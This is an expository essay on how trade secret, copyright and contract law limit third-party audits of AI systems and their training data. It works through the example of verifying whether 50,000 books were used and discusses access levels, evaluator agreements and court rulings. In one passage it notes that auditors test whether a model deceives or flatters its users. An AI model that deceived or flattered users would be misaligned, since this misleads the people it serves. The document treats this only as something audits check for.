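# How Intellectual Property Limits the Auditing of AI Evidence and Training Data

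## What an AI auditor needs to see and who owns it

In an AI audit, someone other than the developer checks a claim about an AI system or whether the system complies with a rule. Some claims concern the system's behaviour, e.g. that a hiring tool scores men and women alike. Others concern how the developer made it, e.g. that medical records were removed from the data before training. An auditor can often test behaviour by using the product, but checking how the system was made usually requires data, code or documents that the developer keeps private. Intellectual property law matters most for access to this private material. The developer may hold trade secrets in it, outside authors may hold copyright in parts of it, and contracts may restrict what the developer or the auditor can do with it.

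Training data are the texts, images and other material from which an AI model learned. During training, software adjusts the model's weights, often many billions of numbers, until the model predicts that material well. The model consists of the weights and the architecture, which is the plan of the calculation, and anyone who has both can run it. The weights contain no readable list of the works used in training, so having the model does not by itself reveal its sources.

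### Auditors and the claims they test

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines an audit more narrowly, as rigorous third-party verification of a leading AI developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. It assumes the auditor has "deep, secure access to non-public information". By that definition, a researcher who puts ten thousand questions to a public chatbot has not audited it. The wider definition suits a discussion of intellectual property better, because researchers whom the developer hasn't invited are arguably the most exposed to legal claims.

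An auditor's access depends on its legal position. Evaluators invited by a developer, such as the nonprofits METR and Transluce, see what their agreement allows. Regulators rely on statutory powers, although some public bodies also test by agreement. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, have examined models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. A court expert inspects what a judge orders a party to produce. Academics mostly use the public product, under the same terms of service as everyone else.

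Rights holders own works that may be in the training data, but they have no access to the data. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a policy document from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), records that some respondents to its consultation wanted creators to be able to request access to datasets and look for copyrighted works. According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), data audits by outsiders have supplied the evidence needed for legal challenges on copyright.

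The access an auditor needs depends on the claim being tested. NTIA noted that inputs and outputs may be enough to find out whether an application discriminates unlawfully. One respondent argued that an auditor who wants to know what a thief could do with a stolen model needs the access the thief would have, including the architecture and parameters. Auditors also test whether a developer's figure for the computing power it used is true and, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, whether a model deceives or flatters its users.

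### The materials and the levels of access

Besides the training data and the weights, an auditor may need source code, logs, documentation and internal test results. The code shows how the developer gathered and filtered data and ran the training. Training logs record which files went into which run, and logs from a deployed product record what users typed and how the system answered. Documentation covers design decisions and procedures, and internal test results show what the developer knew about the model's abilities and faults. Brundage and colleagues give a much longer list that includes board minutes, staff interviews and approval emails. The list, which they call non-exhaustive, includes "training data summaries" but has no separate entry for the data itself.

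A description of a system is often a poor substitute for its code. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) discusses FST, a program that assesses DNA evidence in criminal cases. After a US court ordered disclosure of the source code, an audit found that the program left out weakly informative sections of DNA. Neither the published method nor the documentation disclosed this omission, which later proved to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

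Researchers sort auditors' access into levels. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) took the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and added "outside-the-box" for information about how a developer built and deployed a system. The levels below follow the access table of Brundage and colleagues.

| Level | What the auditor can reach |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of the auditor's choice and the resulting outputs |
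| Grey-box | The above, plus a partial view of the workings, e.g. the chain of thought (the text a model writes while working towards an answer), the probabilities behind its choice of words, or some activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) |
| White-box | The above, plus all activations, the weights and the architecture |
| Outside-the-box | Relevant training data, training details, source code, documentation, logs, organisational records, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and the ability to train it further in a custom manner |

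Outside-the-box access is separate from the other levels, which are cumulative, so an auditor can have the complete weights without seeing any of the training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) likewise describes white-box access as typically covering the weights, training procedure and source code but not the training data. However, the glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* includes training data in white-box access, which contradicts the paper's own table. An agreement for "white-box access" that doesn't list the materials therefore leaves it unclear whether the auditor will get the training data, the most contested material.

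In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that evaluators rarely, if ever, received training data, chains of thought, model internals or even basic documentation of training and deployment. Part of that account is now out of date. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced places for Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

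Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of one of these placements in some detail. It lists a handful of models, selected internal evaluations, transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and safety documentation, but not the models' training corpus. Transluce may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it.

### Copyright, trade secrets and contract

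Copyright protects original expression, such as the text of a novel, a photograph or a computer program, but not facts or ideas. It arises when the author creates the work and normally requires no registration. It gives the owner exclusive rights, chiefly to copy the work and distribute copies. Statutes and courts permit some copying without the owner's consent, in the United States mainly under fair use and in other countries often under exceptions for text and data mining. Much training data consists of other people's works. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI collects public web pages with a crawler called GPTBot, which website owners can block. Leaving the crawler unblocked does not transfer copyright to OpenAI.

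A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret, though the legal tests vary in detail by country. Protection can last as long as the secrecy does, so a single publication may end it. Anthropic says it cannot publicly share information about computing power and training because it is commercially sensitive. Goyal and colleagues note that even black-box access carries some risk for a developer, since outsiders have used it to work out characteristics of a model and extract training data. Auditors often need information that developers keep secret. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites a person with knowledge of past dealings with the laboratories, who said that what the laboratories regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information relevant to a model's risk.

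Contract restricts only those who agree to it, but it can restrict more than either of the other two. A confidentiality agreement may stop an auditor from repeating a fact that copyright doesn't protect, and a website's terms may forbid automated collection of pages that anyone can read. NTIA named liability for breach of contract, along with copyright, among the main risks of outside evaluation. Contracts also bind the developer. A publisher that licenses its archive for training may require the developer to keep the files or the terms of the deal confidential.

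The table shows who usually holds which right. Individual cases will differ, especially where a developer has released its weights or code.

| Material | Copyright | Trade secret | Typical contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual works in the training data | Authors, publishers and their successors; the developer for works it created or bought outright | Seldom anyone, for published works; the supplier, for unpublished ones | Licences from publishers and data suppliers; website terms |
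| The assembled dataset (selection, filtering, proportions) | Possibly whoever compiled it | Developer | Agreements with data suppliers |
| Weights | Unsettled | Developer, unless it has released them | Access agreements; licences for released weights |
| Source code | Developer; outside programmers for open-source parts | Developer, for unpublished parts | Open-source and supplier licences |
| Logs | Possibly users, for longer texts they typed | Developer, for records of training; business customers, for what they entered in confidence | User terms; customer agreements |
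| Documentation and internal test results | Developer; outside authors of test questions | Developer | Confidentiality agreements with staff and evaluators |

The developer holds most of the secrets, while other people hold much of the copyright in the data. The developer can waive its own secrecy and let an auditor in, but it cannot license the copying of a novel that belongs to someone else. If it obtained the novel without permission, giving the auditor a copy may add a further infringement to the one in dispute. The novelist cannot arrange an audit alone either, because a novelist can permit copying of the book but cannot grant access to the developer's servers.

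Privacy and security also restrict access, independently of intellectual property. Training data and user logs may contain personal information, which privacy law protects regardless of who owns the file. Stolen weights could help an attacker, and export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain information. In *The New York Times*'s lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI, Cen and colleagues found arguments based on both trade secrecy and user privacy, as well as disputes over which data and logs the defendants had to retain. A court order that settles the trade secret question would leave the privacy and retention questions open.

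### Seeing, copying and publishing

An auditor may need to do three things with the material, and the law treats them differently. The first is to see it, which depends mainly on secrecy and contract. Copyright rarely prevents an auditor from reading a document on the developer's premises, because it does not give the owner an exclusive right over reading. But the developer can usually refuse to show the document unless a statute, a court or a contract requires it to.

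An auditor who copies works in a dataset may need permission from their copyright owners. Even a program that searches a dataset copies at least parts of it into memory, and whether such a brief copy counts in law depends on the country and the circumstances. Technical arrangements can stop an auditor from taking material away. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* describes "de facto white-box" access, which protects the developer's model by letting the auditor run any process on it but not copy its parameters. A similar arrangement for training data would guard against leaks, but the analysis might still make copies that need the copyright owners' permission or a legal exception.

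Developers have the most reason to resist publication, since it can permanently destroy a trade secret. The agreement between Transluce and OpenAI lets Transluce see more than it may publish. Its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they may not publish results about such models. OpenAI may also request the redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information from the report on its released models, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version.

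### A test claim: 50,000 books

If a developer says that it trained its model without a named collection of 50,000 books, an auditor could refute the claim with one clear match in the data, but would need an account of everything that went into training to confirm it. The auditor should first establish whether the claim concerns the files or the works, because a developer that got the same books from another website could truthfully deny using the collection and still have trained on those books.

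Black-box access gives clues at best. A model that recites a page of one of the books may have learned it from quotations elsewhere, and a model that recites nothing may have learned from the books without memorising them, or may run behind a filter that blocks long quotations. The weights permit further statistical tests but, again, hold no list of sources. To settle the claim an auditor would need:

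- the complete training data for every stage, including the data behind any earlier model from which the developer started
- a copy of the 50,000 books, or reliable digital fingerprints of their text, for comparison
- the code that collected, cleaned and split the data, since cleaning may have removed titles and cut books into fragments
- the training logs, and preferably saved intermediate versions of the model, to show that this dataset and no other produced these weights.

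A sample of the data would not be enough. Suppose a dataset has ten billion documents, with each book counted as one document, and an auditor draws one million documents at random. If all 50,000 books are in the dataset, the sample will contain five of them on average, and the chance that it contains none is below 1%. If the developer used only 500 of the books, the auditor will find none about 95% of the time.

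*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) suggests that outside reviewers may not need the data itself if they can learn its sources, the cleaning decisions and the metadata. This is plausible for predicting dangerous capabilities, the purpose the paper discusses. It works less well for the books, because an entry such as "web pages, 2019 to 2024" may conceal thousands of pirated copies. Full access can also fail. *DCS* (2026), a paper on detecting copyright infringement by AI models, says that some developers keep no complete record of their data sources. An auditor of such a developer could report at most that the surviving records show no trace of the collection.

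The comparison would also involve copying on a large scale. At 100,000 words each, the 50,000 books alone contain five billion words, so the auditor must use software to read them. The books' copyright owners would probably consent to a search for their own works. But the auditor has to search the whole dataset to show that the books are absent, and the rest of it belongs to too many other people to realistically ask. No author has copyright in the result, e.g. that 312 of the books are in the data, because it is a fact, but the developer may claim it as a trade secret.

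## Trade secret law: what it protects and where it yields

A developer can claim a trade secret, for example in how many of the 50,000 books are in its training data, without first proving the claim. No office examines or registers trade secrets the way patent offices do inventions, so the developer has to defend the claim only if someone objects. Hattingh (2025) points out in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that often only a court case settles whether information qualifies as a trade secret. Until then, companies have a reason to treat doubtful material as secret.

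### The legal test

All members of the WTO, the World Trade Organization, must protect "undisclosed information" under Article 39 of the TRIPS Agreement, a treaty on intellectual property that took effect in 1995. The information has to meet three conditions:

- it is secret, i.e. people in the circles that normally deal with such information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it
- it has commercial value because it is secret
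- the person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

Information can be secret "in the precise configuration and assembly of its components", so a new combination of public facts may qualify. The holder can object only to conduct "contrary to honest commercial practices". This includes breach of contract, breach of confidence, and acquisition by a third party who knew of the breach or was grossly negligent in not knowing.

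*Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) repeats the three conditions almost word for word. Its preamble excludes trivial information and the experience and skills employees gain in the normal course of their work.

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 allowed companies to sue for misuse of a trade secret under federal law as well as state law. The federal definition, in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), covers all types of financial, business, scientific and technical information, including compilations and code. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have independent economic value, actual or potential, because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Before 2016, the statute referred instead to what "the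 public" knew. Now a training technique that engineers at every large developer already use does not qualify, even if the public has never heard of it.

US law treats trade secrets as property, but TRIPS does not. Kilic (2024), in *Into Uncharted Waters*, recounts that US negotiators sought this recognition in the treaty without success. Article 39 does not use the word "owner". The difference has little effect on whether a given file qualifies as a trade secret, but it gives developers in the United States a constitutional argument against disclosure laws.

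### Weights, mixtures, filters and test results

Weights that a developer keeps on its own servers easily pass the test. A rival who obtained both the weights and the architecture could run the model without paying to train it. Once the developer releases the weights for anyone to download, they are no longer secret, although the data and code used to produce them may remain secret.

The data mixture, meaning how much of each kind of material went into training and at what stage, also easily qualifies as a trade secret if the developer has not published it. It qualifies even if every dataset in the mixture is public, because the proportions are part of the "configuration".

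Filtering methods vary more in whether they are secret. Every competent engineer knows that developers remove duplicate pages, but the exact rules and thresholds may be secret. Hattingh adds that a company can hold trade secrets in new applications of methods known from other industries, and in knowledge of what does not work. For example, a record of ten failed filters could save a rival the cost of trying them.

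Whether test results qualify as trade secrets is more open to dispute. Kilic describes how the US concept grew from "a process or device for continuous use" in a business, as an influential legal restatement put it in 1939, to nearly any valuable information. A single score from a safety test would probably not have met the 1939 definition, but it might qualify today. Hattingh thinks that even the fact that a developer has achieved a certain capability could be a trade secret. A result showing that a model readily gives dangerous instructions is a weaker candidate. The US test requires that information be valuable because others don't know it, and it isn't obvious what a rival would gain by learning of the fault, even though publication would embarrass the developer. The preamble to the European Union directive is more favorable to the developer, because under it information has commercial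 value wherever disclosure is likely to harm the holder's business or financial interests.

Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, doubt that a company would openly argue that a harmful effect of its system has competitive value worth protecting. That seems right if the company would be disclosing only the result. The developer has a better argument for protecting the test itself, including the questions, the scoring and the way its staff drew out the behaviour, and it may claim that the result can't be understood without them.

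### Showing a secret to an auditor

A developer does not lose a trade secret by showing it to an auditor who has a duty to keep it confidential, just as it does not lose one by sharing it with its own engineers. The test is whether people in the field generally know the information, and confidential disclosure to several auditors does not make it generally known. A confidentiality agreement is also one of the usual "reasonable steps" to protect a secret. A developer that handed over its data mixture without one might later struggle to prove that it had guarded the secret.

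Under Article 4 of the directive, an auditor acts unlawfully by disclosing the secret in breach of a confidentiality agreement or using it beyond what the contract allows. A rival also acts unlawfully if it gets the information from the auditor and ought to have known of the breach. The US definition of misappropriation covers the same conduct. According to the directive's preamble, someone who obtains a secret in a statutory audit does so lawfully but must still observe any confidentiality that the law imposes, even without a contract. In EU law "statutory audit" normally means an audit of company accounts, but Article 3 makes any acquisition lawful if EU or national law requires or allows it.

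Developers still have reasons to refuse, and the most serious is that a court cannot undo a leak. According to the directive's preamble, a holder cannot return to the earlier position once a secret is public, and courts should not enforce a ban against people who had no part in making it public. The developer could sue the auditor for damages, but a small nonprofit could hardly pay for the loss of a method worth billions of dollars.

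Auditors' staff also change jobs, and the obvious next employer is often another AI developer. A former auditor is not allowed to disclose a data mixture, even from memory. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court that covers California, confirms that facts an employee has memorised can be trade secrets, but it treats personal skills separately. This distinction is hard to enforce. Someone who has seen one laboratory abandon an approach will probably steer the next laboratory away from it, perhaps without thinking of this as disclosure, and the first laboratory would struggle to prove it.

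The third reason is control over publication. An auditor's conclusion may reveal a secret even if the auditor quotes no document, so developers ask for redaction rights. Auditors have secrets too, and Farley and Lansang expect some of them to resist oversight that would reveal their methods to competitors. The two suggest timing the release of audits to reduce the harm, or licensing auditors in exchange for some disclosure. A delay would work better for a training method that rivals will soon overtake than for a list of pirated books, which could still lead to a lawsuit years later.

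### Discovery, legal duties and whistleblowing

Trade secret law gives no exclusive right to information. Anyone who works out the same method independently may use and publish it. EU and US law also permit reverse engineering, which means testing a product or taking it apart to learn how it works. A researcher who infers from a public chatbot's answers that the model learned from a particular novel has therefore not stolen a secret. However, the EU directive's preamble accepts contracts that forbid reverse engineering, unless other law limits them, so the researcher's legal position depends largely on the terms they agreed to.

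A legislature can also require a developer to reveal secrets. Article 1 of the directive leaves intact any rule requiring trade secret holders to disclose information to the public or to authorities for reasons of public interest. The United States Code's *§ 1833. Exceptions to prohibitions* exempts otherwise lawful activity by federal, state and local government. Neither text gives a regulator the power to inspect, which must come from another statute. Once an authority holds the information, the law may also allow it to publish. Farley and Lansang cite a 2018 case in which the Supreme Court of Washington State considered zip code data that the ride-hailing company Lyft had given to Seattle. The court thought the data were probably a trade secret, but the city could still release them unless doing so was clearly against the public interest and would cause substantial and irreparable harm.

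The directive protects some disclosures that no law requires. Under Article 5, courts must dismiss a trade secret claim if the defendant acted in any of these ways:

- exercised freedom of expression and information, including the freedom of the media
- revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity in order to protect the general public interest
- as a worker, told workers' representatives what they needed to know for their task
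- protected a legitimate interest that EU or national law recognises.

An auditor who finds that a developer downloaded pirated books could rely on the exception for illegal activity. The defence would be less certain for an auditor who finds that a lawfully built model can help design a weapon, since a dangerous ability is not in itself misconduct. That auditor might have to argue for a legitimate interest instead. The directive also leaves contract law unaffected, so a developer that lost its trade secret claim might still sue for breach of the confidentiality agreement. The national court would then have to decide whether to enforce the agreement.

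The US exception, in *Title 18, §1833* of the United States Code, is narrower. It protects an individual who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers documents filed in court under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with their staff, including contractors and consultants. An employer that omits the notice cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from a worker who should have received it. The immunity does not excuse breaking into a computer system, and its wording refers to liability under trade secret law but does not mention contract.

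Section 1833 does not cover a warning to the public. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, looks to whistleblowers because companies keep so many algorithms secret and courts too often refuse defendants the source code of software that produced the evidence against them. One of the article's examples is Christopher Wylie, who revealed how Cambridge Analytica had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles. He risked liability for breaking nondisclosure agreements, and his disclosures set off a series of federal inquiries. Section 1833 would not protect an auditor who went to a newspaper as Wylie did, though it might protect one who took the same documents to a prosecutor. It would not protect even a disclosure to a prosecutor if the auditor had found a serious risk but no suspected violation of law.

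### The takings argument

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. If a trade secret is property, a law that makes its owner publish it may be a taking, because publication destroys the secret's value.

The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register pesticides. In 1978 Congress authorised the agency to disclose such data to the public and expanded its power to use them when considering rivals' applications. Monsanto objected to both. At the hearing, the government's lawyer argued that the Court had never held a trade secret to be property under the Fifth Amendment. The Court held that Monsanto's data were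 property under that amendment to the extent that state law recognised them as a trade secret.

Whether disclosure amounted to a taking depended on Monsanto's "reasonable investment-backed expectation" when it submitted the data. The Court distinguished three periods.

| Date of submission | Law at the time | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Silent on disclosure of health and safety data | No |
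| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Promised confidentiality for data that the applicant had marked as trade secrets | Possibly |
| After 30 September 1978 | Allowed disclosure | No |

Justice O'Connor dissented on the earliest period and would have treated public disclosure of those data as a taking too. The Court reasoned that in the latest period Monsanto knew the conditions and accepted them to get the commercial advantages of registration.

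The Court held that the lower court had been wrong to block the law, since Monsanto could claim compensation for any taking. The government could go on disclosing data, but it might have to pay. Hattingh incorrectly says the Court struck down part of the law.

Lower courts have sometimes protected companies more strongly. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette ingredients when doing so could reduce risks to public health. Nobody had promised the tobacco companies secrecy, but according to Hattingh, the court inferred a reasonable expectation of it from a legal tradition that had let them keep their ingredients secret. AI developers could try the same reasoning, and xAI has already raised the takings argument in *xAI v. Bonta*, against a California law on training-data summaries.

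Monsanto had given its data to an agency in return for a licence to sell, whereas AI developers have generally sold their models without needing a licence and without giving the government their training records. A statute that applied only to future models could let developers know the terms before they invested. One that also covered models already on sale would be easier to challenge. Hattingh suggests tying disclosure to a benefit such as registration or protection from liability, and thinks access to a particular market arguably counts as one.

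Hattingh also warned in 2025 that four state AI bills could create an expectation of protection that they should avoid creating. The bills, in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York, allowed developers to redact trade secrets from published safety protocols regardless of the public interest in the information. Hattingh proposed forbidding such redactions where the public needs the information to understand a catastrophic risk. Farley and Lansang follow the same logic when they suggest that Congress avoid promising protection in advance.

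### Who decides: the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

EU law offers another answer to disputed claims of secrecy. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet had told CK, among other things, that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight, and it said that a trade secret excused it from disclosing more. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information CK received even suggested that she was creditworthy.

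An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that the company should disclose the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's score. The Court of Justice instead required the company to explain, in terms CK could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied. It held that a complex formula would not meet that requirement by itself. Telling CK how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

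The Court held that a company that believes the required information contains trade secrets must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the individual may see. Austrian law had excluded access as a rule wherever it would compromise a business secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow this, because the authority or court must weigh the interests case by case.

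Auditors cannot use the ruling to demand a developer's training data, because the right belongs to a person about whom a company has made an automated decision and concerns that person's own data. An intelligible explanation also would not be enough for an auditor, who would need something like the expert's list to check whether it was true. The procedure is more useful than the right, because the company cannot judge its own claim and someone with a duty of confidentiality reads the disputed material. Hattingh's second proposal for the US bills would similarly have developers submit their redactions to the state attorney general, who could challenge them.

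Such a procedure requires authorities with time and expertise. In a comment on Mondaq, *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, a law firm expected the ruling to add to supervisory authorities' burden and to raise questions about when and how companies should consult them. Deciding which parts of a large developer's training records are secret would be a much bigger job than assessing a credit-scoring formula, which may fit on a page.

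### Is a list of training sources a secret?

Developers have argued that even a description of their training data would reveal trade secrets, and Hattingh includes training data among the information that can qualify. A complete list of sources might show a rival which obscure archives were worth a licence fee, or that the developer had found a good supply of text in a language others had neglected. The rival could then copy these choices without paying for the search and experiments behind them.

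In *Why Training Data Is Not a Trade Secret*, a reply to the industry, the campaign group Transparency Coalition compares datasets to flour, eggs and water and argues that the skill lies in the preparation. Coca-Cola prints its ingredients on every can but keeps the proportions and method secret, and the group argues that AI developers could do the same. It adds that developers trained many systems on the same datasets, such as Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), WebText2, Books1 and Wikipedia, and that publishers and developers have announced licensing deals openly.

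Not all of the examples support the point. Anyone can download Wikipedia, but WebText2 and Books1 were OpenAI's own collections, and OpenAI's 2020 paper on the model GPT-3 named Books1 without listing the books in it. A deal with a news agency is no longer secret once it is announced, but rivals learn nothing from it about unannounced deals. Even if every source is public, which forty a developer chose and which others it rejected may not be.

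The comparison with food is more persuasive about what the law may require than about what counts as secret. Farley and Lansang cite two Supreme Court decisions. In *Corn Products v. Eddy* (1919), about syrup, the Court found no constitutional right to sell goods without giving the buyer fair information about what they are. In *National Fertilizer v. Bradley* (1937), it upheld a duty to print a chemical analysis on every package of fertiliser. Neither ruling depended on the contents being common knowledge, and the state could require the label even if the manufacturer preferred secrecy. In the Massachusetts cigarette case, which also concerned a list of ingredients, the court ruled against the disclosure requirement.

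Food labels also let companies keep secrets. A US can of Coca-Cola lists "natural flavors", the part of the recipe the company guards, without naming them. An equivalent entry in a list of training sources would be "books" or "licensed data". That would satisfy the campaign group, which asks only for a high-level description, but not an auditor looking for the 50,000 books.

The Transparency Coalition suspects developers are really worried about copyright lawsuits. If so, their trade secret claim is weaker, because the secret's value would lie in avoiding liability rather than in an advantage over competitors. A developer might reply that the US definition refers to anyone who could obtain economic value from the disclosure, which would include an author with a good claim for damages. A court would probably be reluctant to accept this, since any company could then treat evidence of its own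 wrongdoing as a trade secret. Under the preamble to the EU directive, there should be a "legitimate interest" in confidentiality, and Article 5 protects those who reveal illegal activity in the public interest.

The strength of a trade secret claim therefore depends largely on the level of detail. A full list of web addresses with the number of words taken from each has a good chance of qualifying, while the names of a few well-known public datasets have very little. A count of how many of the 50,000 books are in the data has a fairly weak claim, because it would hardly help a rival build a better model. The same is true of whether the data includes a particular novel, which is often all its author wants to know.

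## Copyright: when an auditor may copy training data

A developer's claim to secrecy over how many of the 50,000 books it used may be weak, but an auditor still has to count them. The auditor needs the copyright owners' permission or an exception in copyright law for any step of the count that copies their texts.

### Which steps copy a work

| Step | Does it reproduce a work? | What the auditor needs |
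|---|---|---|
| Reading on the developer's machine | Only briefly, in memory and on the screen | Usually just the developer's consent |
| Copying files to the auditor's machine | Yes, in full | Permission or an exception |
| Indexing and searching | Yes, if the index holds the text or lets someone rebuild it; otherwise only while the software runs | Permission or an exception, in most cases |
| Quoting matches in a report | Yes, unless the passage is too short or ordinary to be original | Fair use or a quotation exception |
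| Keeping a copy for replication | The copy already exists, but the exception that allowed it may run out | An exception that covers storage |

Under US copyright law, a reproduction counts as a copy only if it lasts for more than a "transitory duration". The Ninth Circuit held in *MAI v. Peak* (1993) that loading a program into memory made a copy. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that keeping video in a buffer for 1.2 seconds did not make one. A search program that passes a dataset through memory a fragment at a time looks more like the buffer.

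The EU's general copyright directive of 2001 covers "temporary or permanent reproduction by any means and in any form", but it exempts brief copies that form part of a technical process and enable a lawful use. In 2014 the Court of Justice held that the exemption applies to the copies made on screen and in the cache when someone browses a website. In 2017, in *Stichting Brein v. Wullems*, it refused the exemption to people who streamed films from websites that had no permission to show them. It may also be unavailable to an auditor who scrolls through pirated novels on a developer's server, even if the auditor is looking for pirated material.

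Copying the files to another machine is clearly reproduction everywhere. A developer usually copies content into a dataset, formats it and processes it during training and testing (Verfassungsblog, 2025). An auditor who reruns the pipeline to check its output repeats all of that copying.

Some indexes contain the works. A full-text index, for example, records the position of every word, so anyone who has it can rebuild the book. A program can instead make fingerprints by turning each run of, say, twenty words into a number. The same twenty words always give the same number, and in practice nobody can recover the words from it. The auditor can calculate fingerprints for the 50,000 books and for the dataset, then count the numbers that appear in both. The program has to load the text to do this, but the auditor can then delete the text and keep the numbers.

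Even a short quotation can infringe copyright. In *Infopaq* (2009), the Court of Justice held that an eleven-word extract may be a reproduction if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation. An auditor can report titles and match counts without quoting anything, but a sceptical reader may want to see a few matching passages. Quotation exceptions and fair use will normally cover quoting them.

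Copying the weights may raise the same problem. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, in a case brought by the music rights society GEMA. The same month, the High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion did not store the photographs used to train it. Both were first-instance rulings. An auditor who takes a copy of the weights may therefore need permission in Germany but not in England.

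### Fair use applied to an auditor

The United States has no statute on text and data mining, so an auditor there depends on fair use. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user copied, and the effect on the market for the work. No US court appears to have decided how these factors apply to an audit of training data. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026), filed in the New York litigation against OpenAI, cites the leading decisions on technologies that copy works to analyse them. None of these decisions concerns an AI auditor, so the auditor would have to argue from cases about search tools, plagiarism checks and game consoles.

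The book-search cases help an auditor most on the question of purpose. Google scanned more than 20 million books without asking their authors, so that people could search the text and see short snippets. The Second Circuit held in *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) that this was fair use. A year earlier, in *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust*, it had approved university libraries' use of a search tool that showed which pages of their scanned books contained a term, and how many times, but none of the text. The court called both search tools transformative, meaning that they served a new purpose and did not replace the original. An audit report that lists titles and match counts shows the public less of a book than Google's snippets did.

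The facts of *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009) are even closer to an audit. The company behind the plagiarism checker Turnitin stored students' papers in full and compared new papers with them. Four students sued, and the Fourth Circuit held that the archive was fair use, although the company made money from it. An auditor also stores whole works to check whether someone else has copied them.

Novels are creative, so the nature of the work favours their authors, but this factor made little difference in the book-search cases. As for the amount copied, courts have accepted complete copies where the purpose required them. An auditor can show that an audit requires a complete copy, because a sample of the dataset could easily miss a few hundred books.

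The auditor must also show that it needed to make the copy where it did. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the games company Accolade had copied Sega's programs to learn how to make games that would run on Sega's console. The Ninth Circuit allowed it because copying was the only way to reach the functional parts of the code, which copyright does not protect. An auditor likewise wants to learn an unprotected fact, namely which books are in the dataset. But if the developer lets the auditor search the dataset properly on the developer's servers, the auditor can no longer argue that it had to take a copy away.

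The market factor seems to favour the auditor, since an audit report is no substitute for a novel. Rights holders could point to the risk of a leak. The court examined Google's security before it ruled for Google, and a small audit firm would find that test harder to pass. Rights holders could also claim lost licence fees. In the OpenAI litigation, Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues that robust licensing markets for AI training exist, while Sag argues that owners cannot control markets for transformative uses. Even if the Alliance is right about training, an author suing an auditor would have to show a market for audit licences, and there is little sign of one.

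### The rulings on AI training

In June 2025 two federal judges in California, Alsup in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and Chhabria in *Kadrey v. Meta*, held that training language models on books was fair use. According to Sag, they applied established case law rather than a new rule. If a company may copy a novel to build a system that writes prose, an auditor may presumably copy the same novel to check whether the company did so. Chhabria ruled for Meta largely because the plaintiffs had too little evidence that AI-written books would flood the market for theirs, and he thought other authors might win with better evidence. His concern about market harm hardly affects auditors, because they don't publish competing books.

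The two judges' disagreement over pirated copies is a greater concern for auditors. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites and kept them as a permanent library. Alsup treated the library as a separate use from training and held that it was not fair use. Chhabria considered Meta's downloads together with the training they were for. The dispute continues in New York, where Sag treats the source of the copies as relevant only to market harm, and the Copyright Alliance contends that knowingly using pirated material should weigh heavily against fair use.

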